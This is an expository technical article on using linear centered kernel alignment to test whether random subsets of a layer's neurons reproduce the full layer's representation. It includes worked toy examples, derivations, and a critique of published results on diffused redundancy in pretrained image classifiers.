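# Centered kernel alignment as a test of whether a subset of neurons reproduces a whole layer's representation

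## Layers, neurons and the question of redundancy

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two groups of artificial neurons arrange the same set of inputs. Most researchers use its linear version, which gives a score between 0 and 1. They mostly use it to compare different layers or different networks, but some have also compared a small group of neurons with the layer it came from. If a random tenth of a layer's neurons scores above 0.9 against the whole layer, the other nine tenths may or may not be redundant, depending on what the score measures and on what "redundant" means, which is less settled than it looks.

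### Inputs as rows, neurons as columns

An artificial neural network passes an input, such as a photograph, through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron produces one number per input, called its activation. A layer of 2,048 neurons therefore turns a photograph into a list of 2,048 numbers, called the layer's representation of the photograph.

Stacking the lists of activations for n inputs gives the activation matrix X, with one row per input and one column for each of the p neurons. Neuroscientists arrange brain recordings in the same way, with stimuli as rows. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), who brought CKA to neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, first centre each column by subtracting its mean, so that each entry shows how far a neuron's activation is above or below its average.

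An invented layer of three neurons and four photographs is enough to show the other basic notions.

| Photograph | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat outdoors | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cat indoors | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Dog outdoors | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog indoors | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Neuron A separates cats from dogs, neuron B separates outdoors from indoors, and neuron C is the sum of A and B. A subset keeps k of the p columns and all of the rows, so A and C form a subset of size two.

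The covariance of two neurons is the product of their centred activations, averaged over inputs. It is positive when both tend to be high on the same inputs. For A and C it is (2 + 0 + 0 + 2)/4 = 1, and for A and B it is 0. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which is 1 for A and B and 2 for C. Correlation is covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The correlation between A and C is about 0.71.

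Each photograph can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A principal component is a direction in that space, and the components are ordered by how much of the variance they account for. Here the first component points along (1, 1, 2), which gives C the most weight, and accounts for three quarters of the variance. The second points along (1, −1, 0) and accounts for the rest. The third accounts for none, because C is fixed once A and B are known. The variances along the components, 3, 1 and 0, are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix (the p-by-p table of covariances).

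The participation ratio measures the effective number of dimensions by dividing the square of the sum of those eigenvalues by the sum of their squares. For the toy layer, that is 16/10 = 1.6. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a soft count. If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly D. Adding a tiny eigenvalue barely changes the participation ratio but raises the rank, the strict count of nonzero eigenvalues, by one. The toy layer has rank 2 but a participation ratio of 1.6 because one direction has three times the variance of the other.

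The last tool is the linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced. A probe is a linear classifier, a weighted sum with a cut-off, trained on a layer's activations while the network stays frozen. Its accuracy indicates how much information a simple classifier could extract from the layer. A cat-or-dog probe on the toy layer can put all its weight on A. A probe that uses only C must fail on some photographs, because C is 0 for both the cat indoors and the dog outdoors.

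### Copied, predictable or unneeded

The literature uses "redundancy" for at least three things. A neuron can be a copy of another, as a fourth neuron in the toy layer would be if it had the same column as A. A neuron can also be predictable from several others together. C copies neither A nor B, but a linear formula predicts it exactly from the two of them. Finally, a neuron can be unnecessary for a particular task. In a layer made of A and B alone, B can't be predicted from A, but someone can still drop it if they only need to sort cats from dogs and not outdoors from indoors.

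The search for copies of neurons usually starts with correlations. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) clustered neurons in the language models BERT and XLNet by how strongly their activations were correlated over a large set of words. They then kept one random neuron per cluster and trained classifiers on the remaining neurons. This removed 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's without lowering average accuracy across their tasks. At the clustering threshold behind those figures, though, neurons with an absolute correlation of about 0.3 can share a cluster, so many of them are copies only in a loose sense. The results show only that the classifiers could do the tasks without the discarded neurons.

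Copying can also happen between groups of neurons. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) kept random chunks of the last hidden layer of wide image classifiers and silenced the rest of the layer, without retraining. Chunks of about 100 neurons out of 512 still correctly classified nearly all the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Linear regression from chunks of that size also reconstructed the entire layer almost perfectly, and the leftover errors looked like independent noise. They call such chunks clones. The neurons within a clone need not resemble one another, but the clone as a whole duplicates what another clone carries. Clones appeared only when training included weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and continued until the network made no errors on its training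 set.

In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) prove by construction that the predictable neurons in a layer and the unneeded ones can be entirely different. They call a unit "redundant" if its activity is a linear combination of the activity of others in the layer, and "prunable" if removing it leaves the network's output about the same. Their simplest case duplicates a layer and gives the duplicates outgoing weights of zero, which makes them both redundant and prunable. If unrelated neurons replace the duplicates, still with outgoing weights of zero, the new neurons are prunable but not redundant.

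A neuron can be perfectly predictable from another and still affect the output when it is removed. Suppose a neuron feeds the output with weight 2, and we replace it with two identical copies weighted 51 and −49. The weights still sum to 2, so the network computes the same function, and each copy's activation is perfectly predictable from the other's. But deleting the second copy raises the contribution from 2 times the activation to 51 times. To keep the output unchanged, we would also have to reduce the surviving weight from 51 to 2. A statistic computed from activations alone is therefore not enough to determine the effect of removing a neuron from a running network, because it contains no information about the outgoing weights.

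Text embeddings show how much "unneeded" can differ from the other two senses. An embedding is the list of numbers that a text encoder outputs for a passage, and its dimensions play the role of neurons. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, found across six encoders and 26 tasks that deleting a random half of the dimensions reduced performance by less than 10%. Duplication among dimensions does not seem to be the explanation, because the correlations between them fell during training while half-size embeddings held up about equally well throughout. They propose instead that many dimensions slightly hurt performance, so a random cut removes harmful dimensions along with helpful ones. In one encoder they count 430 harmful dimensions out of 1,024, but the effect of any single dimension is a few ten-thousandths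 of the benchmark score, so the exact count probably deserves little weight.

The effect of removing dimensions also depends on the task. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), it harmed classification least, followed by clustering, and did more harm to retrieval and judgments of sentence similarity. A dimension that is useless for sorting reviews into positive and negative may still help a search distinguish two nearly identical documents.

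### Why anyone would keep a tenth of a layer

If we keep 10% of the neurons, have we kept the representation? People who ask this want different things from the answer.

*Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that it is not well understood whether features are concentrated in a few neurons or spread over the entire layer. If any random tenth of a layer's neurons can stand in for the whole, searching that layer for the few neurons that matter is probably a mistake. *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (Mele, Castagna and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the neurons worth keeping. It reduces each neuron's activation to its sign and searches, without using labels, for the subset that best preserves the distinctions between the layer's patterns of signs. In small networks, the chosen subsets predicted better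 than random ones of equal size, most clearly when few neurons remained, so a random subset that works well may still not be the best of its size.

Others want to use less computation in transfer, which means reusing a trained network's activations for a new task. Dalvi and colleagues kept 97% of the performance on several language tasks while using fewer than 100 neurons, and they sped up tasks that label each word by as much as 6.2 times.

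The plainest reason to shorten embeddings is to save storage, since a search system may hold one for every document in a collection. Developers often train encoders for this purpose with Matryoshka representation learning, which adds terms to the training objective so that the first 64, 128 or 256 dimensions also work by themselves. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026), in *To MRL or not to MRL*, trained pairs of encoders, one with this method and one without, and truncated the embeddings from both. The ordinary embeddings matched or beat the specially trained ones until about 80% of the dimensions were removed.

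To save storage, a subset of neurons only needs to keep the dimensions the task uses. Good task performance is not enough to show how features are spread across a layer, because a task can succeed using a small part of the information in the layer.

### A coefficient from the 1970s

Statisticians used this score, which they call the RV coefficient, before it was applied to neural networks. *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence. Literature review* (2013) credits the name to Yves Escoufier in 1973. The coefficient extends correlation from single variables to groups of them. *Multivariate data analysis* (2008) points out that it reduces to the squared correlation when each group has just one variable. Neurons A and C in the toy layer would therefore score 0.5 against each other.

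Robert and Escoufier (1976), in *A Unifying Tool for Linear Multivariate Statistical Methods*, consider two tables of measurements on the same n individuals. Each table places the individuals as n points in a space, and the RV coefficient measures how similar the two configurations of points are. Most of the paper recasts classical methods, including principal components and regression, as ways of maximizing RV. But it also proposes RV as a measure of how well "the problem of discarding variables" has been solved, which is a very early use of the coefficient to compare a part with the whole.

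A year later, Escoufier (1977) described several versions of that problem in *Operators Related to a Data Matrix*. The first is to choose some variables, use them "as they are", and maximise their RV with the full table. If the individuals are inputs and the variables are neurons, this RV is the linear CKA between k neurons of a layer and all p of them, which is the subset score. His other versions allow more freedom, such as reweighting the chosen variables or using them in a regression to reproduce the full table.

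Later statisticians tended to take that freedom. *Variable selection and the interpretation of principal subspaces* (Cadima and Jolliffe, 2001) addresses the general problem of finding variables that stand in for a full set or for its leading principal components. *The subselect R package* (Cadima, Cerdeira and colleagues, 2023) describes software that uses RV for this purpose, and reports an example in which four of 62 variables reach an RV of 0.83. The program first uses the four variables to predict all 62 as well as a linear formula can, then compares the predictions with the originals, so the 0.83 is not a subset score. In the toy layer, A and C predict B exactly (B is C minus A), so the regression version gives 1, while the two raw columns score about 0.96.

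These statisticians were also looking for the best subset. Duarte Silva, in *Discarding Variables in Principal Component Analysis*, says that checking every subset is feasible only up to around 25 variables, and a layer with 2,048 neurons is far beyond that. Researchers on neural networks have mostly drawn subsets at random instead, which tests how good a typical subset is rather than how good the best one can be.

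Centered kernel alignment (CKA) came to neural networks separately, from work on kernels, which are functions that measure the similarity of two inputs. Kornblith and colleagues adopted it to compare layers across networks that differ in width or in their random starting weights, and noted that it equals RV when the kernel is the plain dot product. They also proved that a measure that ignores any invertible linear transformation of the activations, as several earlier ones did, cannot tell two layers apart once the activation matrices have as many independent columns as there are inputs. CKA avoids this by giving more weight to directions with large variance. Linear CKA shares RV's weaknesses, however. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite statistical work from 2007 and 2008 on RV's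 unreliability when variables far outnumber samples.

In 2023 Nanda and colleagues used CKA to compare part of a layer with the whole. Their diffused redundancy hypothesis holds that many random subsets of a layer, once large enough, perform about as well as the full layer on a variety of tasks. Redundancy means that a subset can replace the whole layer, and diffusion means that it hardly matters which subset. To test for redundancy, they computed the subset score for random subsets of a network's penultimate layer and separately trained linear probes on such subsets. To test for diffusion, they repeated each measurement over several random draws and looked at the spread. They write that a subset score close to 1 is "a strong indication that the diffused redundancy hypothesis holds". But the hypothesis is about task performance, and they explain the redundancy as features being replicated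 across the layer, so it draws on both senses of "redundant", unneeded and copied. Linear CKA compares two arrangements of points, so it doesn't directly measure either task performance or replication.

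## How linear CKA is computed for a subset and its layer

Linear CKA represents the arrangement of a set of inputs by the dot product between the activation vectors of every pair of inputs. The subset score is the cosine between two tables of these dot products, one computed from k of the layer's neurons and the other from all p.

### From activations to a score

1. Record the layer's activations on n inputs.
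2. Centre each column to get the activation matrix X. The columns of the chosen neurons form a smaller matrix, X_S.
3. Take the dot product of every pair of rows. For the whole layer this gives the n-by-n Gram matrix XX′, and for the subset it gives X_S X_S′. (The prime means that rows and columns swap places.)
4. Multiply the two Gram matrices entry by entry and add up the products. The total is their inner product, written ⟨X_S X_S′, XX′⟩.
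5. Divide by the Frobenius norm of each Gram matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

In one line:

CKA = ⟨X_S X_S′, XX′⟩ / (‖X_S X_S′‖ ‖XX′‖)

An entry of a Gram matrix is large and positive when two inputs push the same neurons away from their averages in the same direction, and negative when the inputs push those neurons in opposite directions. Steps 4 and 5 treat each Gram matrix as a list of n² numbers and compute the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The score is 1 only if one matrix is a multiple of the other.

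Nanda and colleagues represent the subset by multiplying the layer's activations by a vector of ones and zeros, which sets the neurons outside the subset to zero instead of deleting them. The score is the same either way, because a column of zeros adds nothing to any dot product. A neuron that gives the same activation on every input also has no effect on the score, since centring turns its column into zeros. If a subset contains only such neurons, its score is undefined because the formula becomes 0/0.

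### The same score from covariances

We can also get the score by comparing neurons instead of inputs. Write x_is for the centred activation of neuron s on input i. The inner product in step 4 is a sum over all pairs of inputs i and j, all subset neurons s and all layer neurons m, of the product x_is x_js x_im x_jm. If we add over the inputs first, each pair of neurons contributes the sum of x_is x_im over i, multiplied by the sum of x_js x_jm over j. Those are the same number, so each pair of neurons contributes a square, and the total is ‖X_S′X‖². The same argument shows that ‖XX′‖ = ‖X′X‖. The feature form of linear CKA is therefore:

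CKA = ‖X_S′X‖² / (‖X_S′X_S‖ ‖X′X‖)

The numerator is a sum of squares, so the score can't be negative. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) uses this argument to show that centred alignment lies between 0 and 1, although a cosine can be as low as −1. The score is 0 only if every neuron in one set is uncorrelated with every neuron in the other. That can't happen between a subset and its own layer, because the layer contains the subset's neurons.

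Apart from a constant factor, the numerator is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a statistic for testing whether two sets of variables are independent. With plain dot products, HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between every neuron in one set and every neuron in the other, so a value of 0 rules out only linear relationships. CKA is the HSIC between the two sets divided by the geometric mean of each set's HSIC with itself. The covariances can use either n or n − 1 as the divisor, because the divisor cancels in this ratio.

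Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starting weights, then matched each layer of one copy to the most similar layer of another. Linear CKA found the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with only 22.2% for linear HSIC, which omits the division.

The feature form needs less memory and computation than the Gram form when there are more inputs than neurons, and more when there are fewer. The Gram form needs tables with n² entries and roughly n²p multiplications, while the feature form needs p² entries and roughly np² multiplications. For 2,048 neurons and 10,000 images, the Gram form's tables have 100 million entries and the feature form's have about 4 million, and the feature form does about a fifth of the multiplications. *SOTAlign* (2026), a method for aligning vision and language models, points out that when the two sets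 of neurons come from different models, the numerator needs only a table with one row per neuron in the first set and one column per neuron in the second.

The feature form also lets us score any subset from the layer's covariance matrix, so we can score a thousand random subsets without going back to the activations. X′X is n times the covariance matrix, and X_S′X consists of the k rows of X′X that belong to the chosen neurons. The score is the sum of the squared entries in the subset's k rows of the covariance matrix, divided by the product of the norm of the subset's own k-by-k block and the norm of the whole matrix. RDocumentation's *rv.coef* entry describes a function for the statisticians' regression version of the score, which also takes just a covariance matrix and a list of indices.

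According to *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), a naive computation has to hold the activations for the entire dataset in memory, which is hard for large networks, so the paper averages HSIC over small batches of inputs. Nanda and colleagues also use an implementation that can work in batches. Averaging over batches requires the debiased estimate, because plain HSIC is too high when a batch has few inputs. If the covariance matrix fits in memory, an exact alternative is to keep running sums of the activations and of their products, and to subtract the means at the end.

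### Three neurons by hand

On four inputs, the cat-or-dog and outdoors-or-indoors neurons of the earlier toy layer have activations a = (1, 1, −1, −1) and b = (1, −1, 1, −1). The new layer consists of two copies of a and one of b. All three columns already have mean zero.

The activation vectors of the four inputs are (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1), (−1, −1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1), so the layer's Gram matrix is:

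| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Input 2 | 1 | 3 | −3 | −1 |
| Input 3 | −1 | −3 | 3 | 1 |
| Input 4 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

The squared entries of the layer's Gram matrix add up to 80, so its norm is √80, or about 8.94. The Gram matrix for the subset {a} has 1 wherever two inputs show the same animal and −1 everywhere else, so its norm is √16 = 4. Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry gives products that add up to 8 in each row and 32 in total. The CKA score is therefore 32/(4 × 8.94) = 0.894.

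The feature form takes less work. The two copies of a have covariance 1 with each other and 0 with b, and every variance is 1. The covariance matrix has five entries equal to 1 and four equal to 0, so its norm is √5.

| Subset | Squared entries in the subset's rows | Norm of the subset's block | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 2 | 1 | 2/√5 = 0.894 |
| {a, a} | 4 | 2 | 4/(2√5) = 0.894 |
| {b} | 1 | 1 | 1/√5 = 0.447 |
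| {a, b} | 3 | √2 | 3/√10 = 0.949 |

Adding the second copy of a to a subset that contains the first doesn't change the score, because it only doubles every entry of the subset's Gram matrix. Neuron b scores half as much as a, although each splits the inputs into two equal groups. The layer has two neurons for the animal and one for the setting, so its dot products depend more on the animal.

The subset {a, b} scores below 1 even though it contains all the information in the layer, since the third neuron is a copy. The score is lower because animal and setting have equal weight in the subset, while animal has twice the weight of setting in the full layer. The subset {a} scores only 0.055 less than {a, b}, even though it contains no information about the setting.

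Like the subset score, *Kernel Alignment for Unsupervised Feature Selection via Matrix Factorization* (2024) looks for features whose dot products align with those of the full set, but its objective is the unnormalised inner product, which is not divided by the norms. In the example, this inner product is 64 for {a, a} and 48 for {a, b}, so on its own it would favour the two copies over the pair that keeps both distinctions.

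### Rotations, reflections and scale

Some changes to a set of neurons don't affect linear CKA. Rotating or reflecting the points in activation space preserves every dot product, so the Gram matrix stays the same. Reordering the neurons is a special case of this. Adding a constant to a neuron has no effect because centring removes it. Multiplying all the activations in a set by one number multiplies its Gram matrix by the square of that number, which cancels in the division.

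These invariances apply to the two sets after the subset is chosen. Rotating the entire layer before drawing the subset changes the neurons we draw from. For example, rotating the example layer onto its principal components gives the columns √2·a, b and a column of zeros. The rotated layer scores 1 against the original, but it has no pair of identical neurons, and the subset containing only the zero column has no score. Two layers can therefore be equivalent according to linear CKA while their random subsets score differently, because the subset score depends on how a layer divides its representation among individual neurons.

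Rescaling only one neuron, however, can change the scores. If we triple b, the setting has nine times its former weight in the layer's Gram matrix. The score of {a} falls from 0.894 to 0.217, while that of {b} rises from 0.447 to 0.976. The network's output can stay the same, because dividing b's outgoing weights by three cancels the tripling.

Kornblith and colleagues chose this sensitivity to scale deliberately. Any invertible linear transformation is a rotation or reflection, followed by a stretch along each axis and another rotation or reflection. A measure that ignored both rotations and the rescaling of single neurons would therefore ignore every invertible linear transformation, and they had shown that such measures fail when neurons outnumber inputs. They also argue that scale carries information, because networks with different random starting weights develop similar high-variance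 components, and gradient descent, the usual training method, learns fastest along such directions in the linear case.

Dividing each column by its standard deviation removes the differences in scale and replaces covariances with correlations. In the tripled example, this restores the original scores. But it also changes what the coefficient measures, and *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence. Literature review* says it is crucial to consider such preprocessing when interpreting the coefficient. The steps that Nanda and colleagues list include centring but not standardisation, so their subset scores give more weight to neurons with large variance.

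### How much each shared direction counts

Kornblith and colleagues also rewrite linear CKA in terms of principal components. Let u_i be the positions of the n inputs along the layer's i-th component, rescaled into a vector of length 1, and let λ_i be the matching eigenvalue of the Gram matrix, which is n times the variance along that component. Let v_j and μ_j be the same quantities for the subset. Then:

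CKA = Σ_i Σ_j λ_i μ_j (u_i · v_j)² / (√(Σ_i λ_i²) √(Σ_j μ_j²))

The squared dot product (u_i · v_j)² measures how strongly a component of the layer and a component of the subset are correlated across the inputs. It is 1 when they are perfectly correlated, positively or negatively, and 0 when they are uncorrelated. Linear CKA weights each squared dot product by the product of the two components' variances.

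In the example, the layer has eigenvalues 8 for the animal and 4 for the setting, while {a, b} has 4 for each. The two sets have exactly the same components, so the numerator is 8 × 4 + 4 × 4 = 48. The denominator is √80 × √32, or about 50.6, which gives 0.949 again. When two sets have the same components, the score is the cosine between their lists of eigenvalues, here (8, 4) and (4, 4).

The weight linear CKA gives a component falls quickly as the component's variance decreases. If a layer has two components, the second with a tenth of the variance of the first, a subset that captures the first perfectly and misses the second still has a CKA of 0.995, the cosine between (10, 1) and (1, 0).

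Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older way to compare layers, does not weight directions by their variance. One common version averages the squared correlations between the best-matching directions of the two sets of neurons, using as many directions as the smaller set has neurons. For a subset and its own layer, this average is always 1 if no neuron in the subset is a linear combination of the others, because the layer contains every direction in the subset. Even {b} alone would score 1. Linear CKA at least reflects what the subset is missing, in proportion to the variance of the missing part.

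### Dot products, not rankings

Nanda and colleagues informally describe linear CKA as measuring whether two representations "rank the n points similarly", with similarity "based on cosine distances". Both parts of this description are wrong, though their appendix gives the correct steps.

Linear CKA uses the sizes of the dot products, which ranking discards. A layer with ten copies of a and one b puts the pairs of inputs in the same order of similarity as the example layer, so a measure based on ranks would not distinguish the two. Their linear CKA is the cosine between (2, 1) and (10, 1), which is 0.934.

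Linear CKA takes the cosine between the two Gram matrices, not between inputs. It does not divide each input's activation vector by its length, as cosine distance would, so an input whose centred vector is ten times as long as another's has a dot product with itself that is 100 times as large. A few inputs far from the average can therefore have a large effect on the score.

Linear CKA can also be described in terms of distances, provided they are squared Euclidean distances. The squared distance between inputs i and j is G_ii + G_jj − 2G_ij, where G is the Gram matrix. Centring a table of these distances, so that each row and each column sums to zero, removes the first two terms and leaves −2 times the centred Gram matrix. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) uses this relation to connect CKA with representational similarity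 analysis (RSA), the method that neuroscientists prefer. RSA gives the same number as linear CKA if it uses squared Euclidean distances, centres them, and compares the centred tables by cosine similarity. The proof does not cover versions of RSA that compare ranks using Spearman's correlation.

### Centring mistakes

Leaving out the centring can make the score misleadingly high. Many networks use an activation function that sets negative values to zero, so their neurons have positive means. If we add 10 to every activation in the example and skip step 2, all the activation vectors point in roughly the same direction, so their dot products are large and positive. The score of {b} rises from 0.447 to 0.991, although the differences between the inputs' activations haven't changed.

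Omitting centring can also make the score too low. In an example from Cortes and colleagues, where points separate perfectly into two classes, the centred score between points and labels is always 1. Without centring, it drops to 0.71 when the classes are equal in size. They also tested whether alignment with the labels predicts the accuracy of a classifier or regression. On the Splice dataset, the correlation with accuracy was 0.95 for the centred score and −0.45 for the uncentred one.

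A program can centre the columns of the activations, or it can centre the Gram matrix afterwards by making its rows and columns sum to zero. Cortes and colleagues prove that both methods give the same matrix. They also prove that the inner product in step 4 is correct even if only one Gram matrix is centred. The norms in step 5, however, require both to be centred. If a program centres only one, the numerator will be right, but the denominator can be too large, which makes the score too low.

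A more serious error is to subtract each input's mean across neurons instead of each neuron's mean across inputs. In the example, this turns both (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1) into (0, 0, 0), so the two most dissimilar inputs in the layer become identical.

### Convolutional layers

Many image networks have convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of activations with one value per position. For n images, the layer outputs a block of n × height × width × channels numbers. Computing CKA requires first turning this block into a table.

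*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, describes two ways to flatten the block. The first keeps one row per image and makes every position in every channel a separate column. A layer with 2,048 channels on a 7-by-7 grid then has 100,352 columns, so the Gram form usually takes less computation. Information about which columns were neighbours in the image is lost. The second makes every position in every image a separate row and keeps one column per channel. It compares patches of images instead of whole images, and the two networks being compared must have grids of the same size, or one grid must be rescaled.

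A third option is to average each channel over its positions, which leaves one row per image and one column per channel. Many image classifiers do this just before their final layer. Averaging can erase information. For example, a channel that responds with +1 on the left and −1 on the right for cats, and the reverse for dogs, averages to 0 for both.

The choice also affects the centring. With a column for every position, step 2 subtracts a separate mean at each position. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) uses a variant of CKA that first subtracts one mean per channel, taken over all images and positions. With this variant, if a channel responds more strongly in the middle of every image, that shared pattern stays in the activations unless a later step centres the Gram matrix.

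For a subset score, flattening also determines what counts as a neuron. A random tenth of the columns from the first kind of table includes scattered positions from nearly every channel, while a tenth of the channels leaves out the other channels entirely. The two scores can differ a lot because neighbouring positions in a channel often have similar activations, so scattered positions can stand in for the ones left out.

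## What the test found in pretrained image networks

Nanda and colleagues ran both of their tests, subset scores and linear probes, on pretrained image classifiers. The two tests gave different results for how many neurons a layer can lose.

The researchers expected redundancy partly because of neural collapse, the tendency of a classifier's penultimate layer to map all the images of a class to nearly the same point. For K classes that gives K points, which span at most K − 1 dimensions after centring. If a layer of 2,048 neurons collapsed completely onto the 1,000 classes of the photograph dataset ImageNet-1k, it would use at most 999 dimensions. But we can't tell from this whether a random subset of neurons would be enough to sort other photographs into other classes.

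### The experiment

The main comparison is between two versions of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. Both were trained on ImageNet-1k, one with standard training and the other with adversarial training, which makes small changes to the training images to fool the network. The penultimate layer has 2,048 neurons in both versions.

Nanda and colleagues ran the two networks on four other datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes), Flowers (102 classes) and Oxford-IIIT Pets (37 classes). They drew five random subsets of neurons at each of several sizes. For each subset, they computed the subset score, trained a linear probe on the subset, and compared its test accuracy with that of a probe trained on all 2,048 neurons.

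Each subset gets its own probe, so the accuracy measures how well a new classifier can do using only those neurons, rather than how the original network would perform with the other neurons removed.

Results varied little among the five random draws of neurons. Nanda and colleagues took this as evidence that the redundancy is spread across the layer, although large random subsets can get similar scores for other reasons.

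### Turning redundancy into a number

They summarise each curve with a measure called DR, for diffused redundancy:

DR = 1 − f/p

Here p is the number of neurons in the layer, and f is the smallest subset size at which random subsets reach, on average, a fraction δ of the full layer's performance. The user chooses the tolerance δ. Performance can mean either probe accuracy or CKA. With CKA, the average subset score has to reach δ, because the full layer has a CKA of 1 with itself. A DR of 0.90 at δ = 0.9 means a random tenth of the neurons gives at least 90% of the full layer's performance on average.

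The layer with two copies of the cat-or-dog neuron a and one outdoors-or-indoors neuron b shows how much DR depends on the task. The average subset score is 0.745 for single neurons and 0.931 for pairs, so at δ = 0.9 we need two neurons and the CKA-based DR is 1/3. A cat-or-dog probe also gives 1/3, because every pair contains a copy of a, while a probe on b alone performs at chance. An outdoors-or-indoors probe performs at chance on the pair {a, a}, which lowers the average accuracy of pairs to 83%, so it needs all three neurons and its DR is 0.

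A tolerance of 0.9 is also fairly generous. If a probe on the full layer is 90% accurate, a subset passes when a probe on it is 81% accurate, even though that probe makes nearly twice as many errors.

Nanda and colleagues report the following probe-based DR values at that tolerance for six networks trained on ImageNet-1k. The two ViT networks are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

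| Network | Neurons in layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| ViT S-32 | 384 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

For ResNet50, a random 10% of the layer's neurons is enough on CIFAR-10 and Pets, but Flowers needs 80%. Nanda and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-100 and Flowers need more neurons because they have more classes. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because Pets has almost four times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and the same DR.

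The 24 entries contain just six different numbers because Nanda and colleagues tried only a few subset sizes. An entry of 0.50 means half the layer was enough and the next smaller size they tried was not, so the true threshold could be well below half.

DR is also measured as a fraction of the layer, so wide layers look more redundant. On CIFAR-10, the values in the table correspond to about 205 neurons for VGG16 and ResNet50, 102 for WideResNet50-2 and ResNet18, and 115 for the two vision transformers. The widest layer has more than ten times as many neurons as the narrowest, but the number needed varies only by a factor of two, so most of the gap between DR values of 0.70 and 0.95 on this dataset comes from differences in width. On CIFAR-100, the number needed varies more, from 192 to 1,024.

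### Where CKA and the probes disagree

In the adversarially trained ResNet50, a random 10% of the neurons had a CKA above 0.9 with the full layer. The standard ResNet50 needed a larger share of its neurons to reach any given score. The probes also showed more redundancy in the adversarially trained network.

Nanda and colleagues also compared random subsets with each other. Averaged over ten pairs, the CKA between two subsets was about 0.8 when each contained 10% of the neurons in the adversarially trained layer, and about the same when each contained 20% of the neurons in the standard layer. They offer this similarity as an initial explanation for why almost any subset works.

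The similarity between two subsets adds little information to the subset score, because either can be estimated from the other. Let G be the layer's Gram matrix and N the typical norm of a subset's Gram matrix. Averaged over all subsets of k of the layer's p neurons, the subset's Gram matrix is (k/p)G. Its average inner product with G is (k/p)‖G‖², which gives a subset score c of about (k/p)‖G‖/N. For two subsets drawn independently, the average inner product is (k/p)²‖G‖², and dividing by N² gives c². If the norms don't vary much between subsets, a subset score of 0.9 thus implies a score of about 0.81 between two subsets, close to the reported value. Similarly, a score of 0.8 between two subsets that each contain a fifth of the standard layer's neurons implies a subset score of about 0.89.

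The CKA curves looked much the same on all four datasets, while the probe curves differed a lot. On Flowers, a random fifth of the standard ResNet50's layer should have a CKA score of about 0.89, by the estimate above, but a probe needs four fifths of the neurons to reach 90% of its full accuracy. Nanda and colleagues concluded that downstream performance is the "harder" test. They used probes for the rest of the study and put the remaining CKA results in an appendix.

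The CKA score hardly changes between Pets and Flowers, so it can't predict that a tenth of the layer is enough for one and far too little for the other. The scores may be similar across datasets because of how CKA weights variance. It is also unclear how impressive a score of 0.9 is, since even a subset of a layer with no redundancy would score above zero.

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that high similarity is not sufficient for similar downstream performance, but they wrongly call it necessary. In the toy layer, {b} has a similarity of only 0.447 to the full layer and still separates outdoors from indoors perfectly.

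### Principal components and random projections

To find out why random subsets do well, Nanda and colleagues compared probes on k random neurons with probes on the layer's top k principal components. The probes on random neurons were less accurate when k was below about 20% of the layer, and about as accurate above that. Probes on the bottom k components, which have the least variance, were much less accurate than either.

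They infer from equal accuracy that a large enough random subset captures roughly as much variance as k dimensions can. That may be true, but the evidence is weak, because two sets of features can both contain everything the task requires and still capture different amounts of variance.

Results for text encoders are similar. In a 2025 study, Takeshita and colleagues halved the number of dimensions in the embeddings of six encoders, either by removing dimensions at random or by using principal components. On classification tasks, the random halves kept 95% to 98% of the original performance, and principal components kept 98% to just over 100%. On retrieval, principal components did better than random removal for four encoders and worse for the other two.

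Nanda and colleagues also multiplied the layer's activations by a random matrix to get k new features, each a random mixture of all the neurons. More surprisingly, probes on these mixtures did significantly worse than probes on k actual neurons. The researchers conclude that the network's own neurons are a better way to reduce the layer to fewer features than arbitrary directions.

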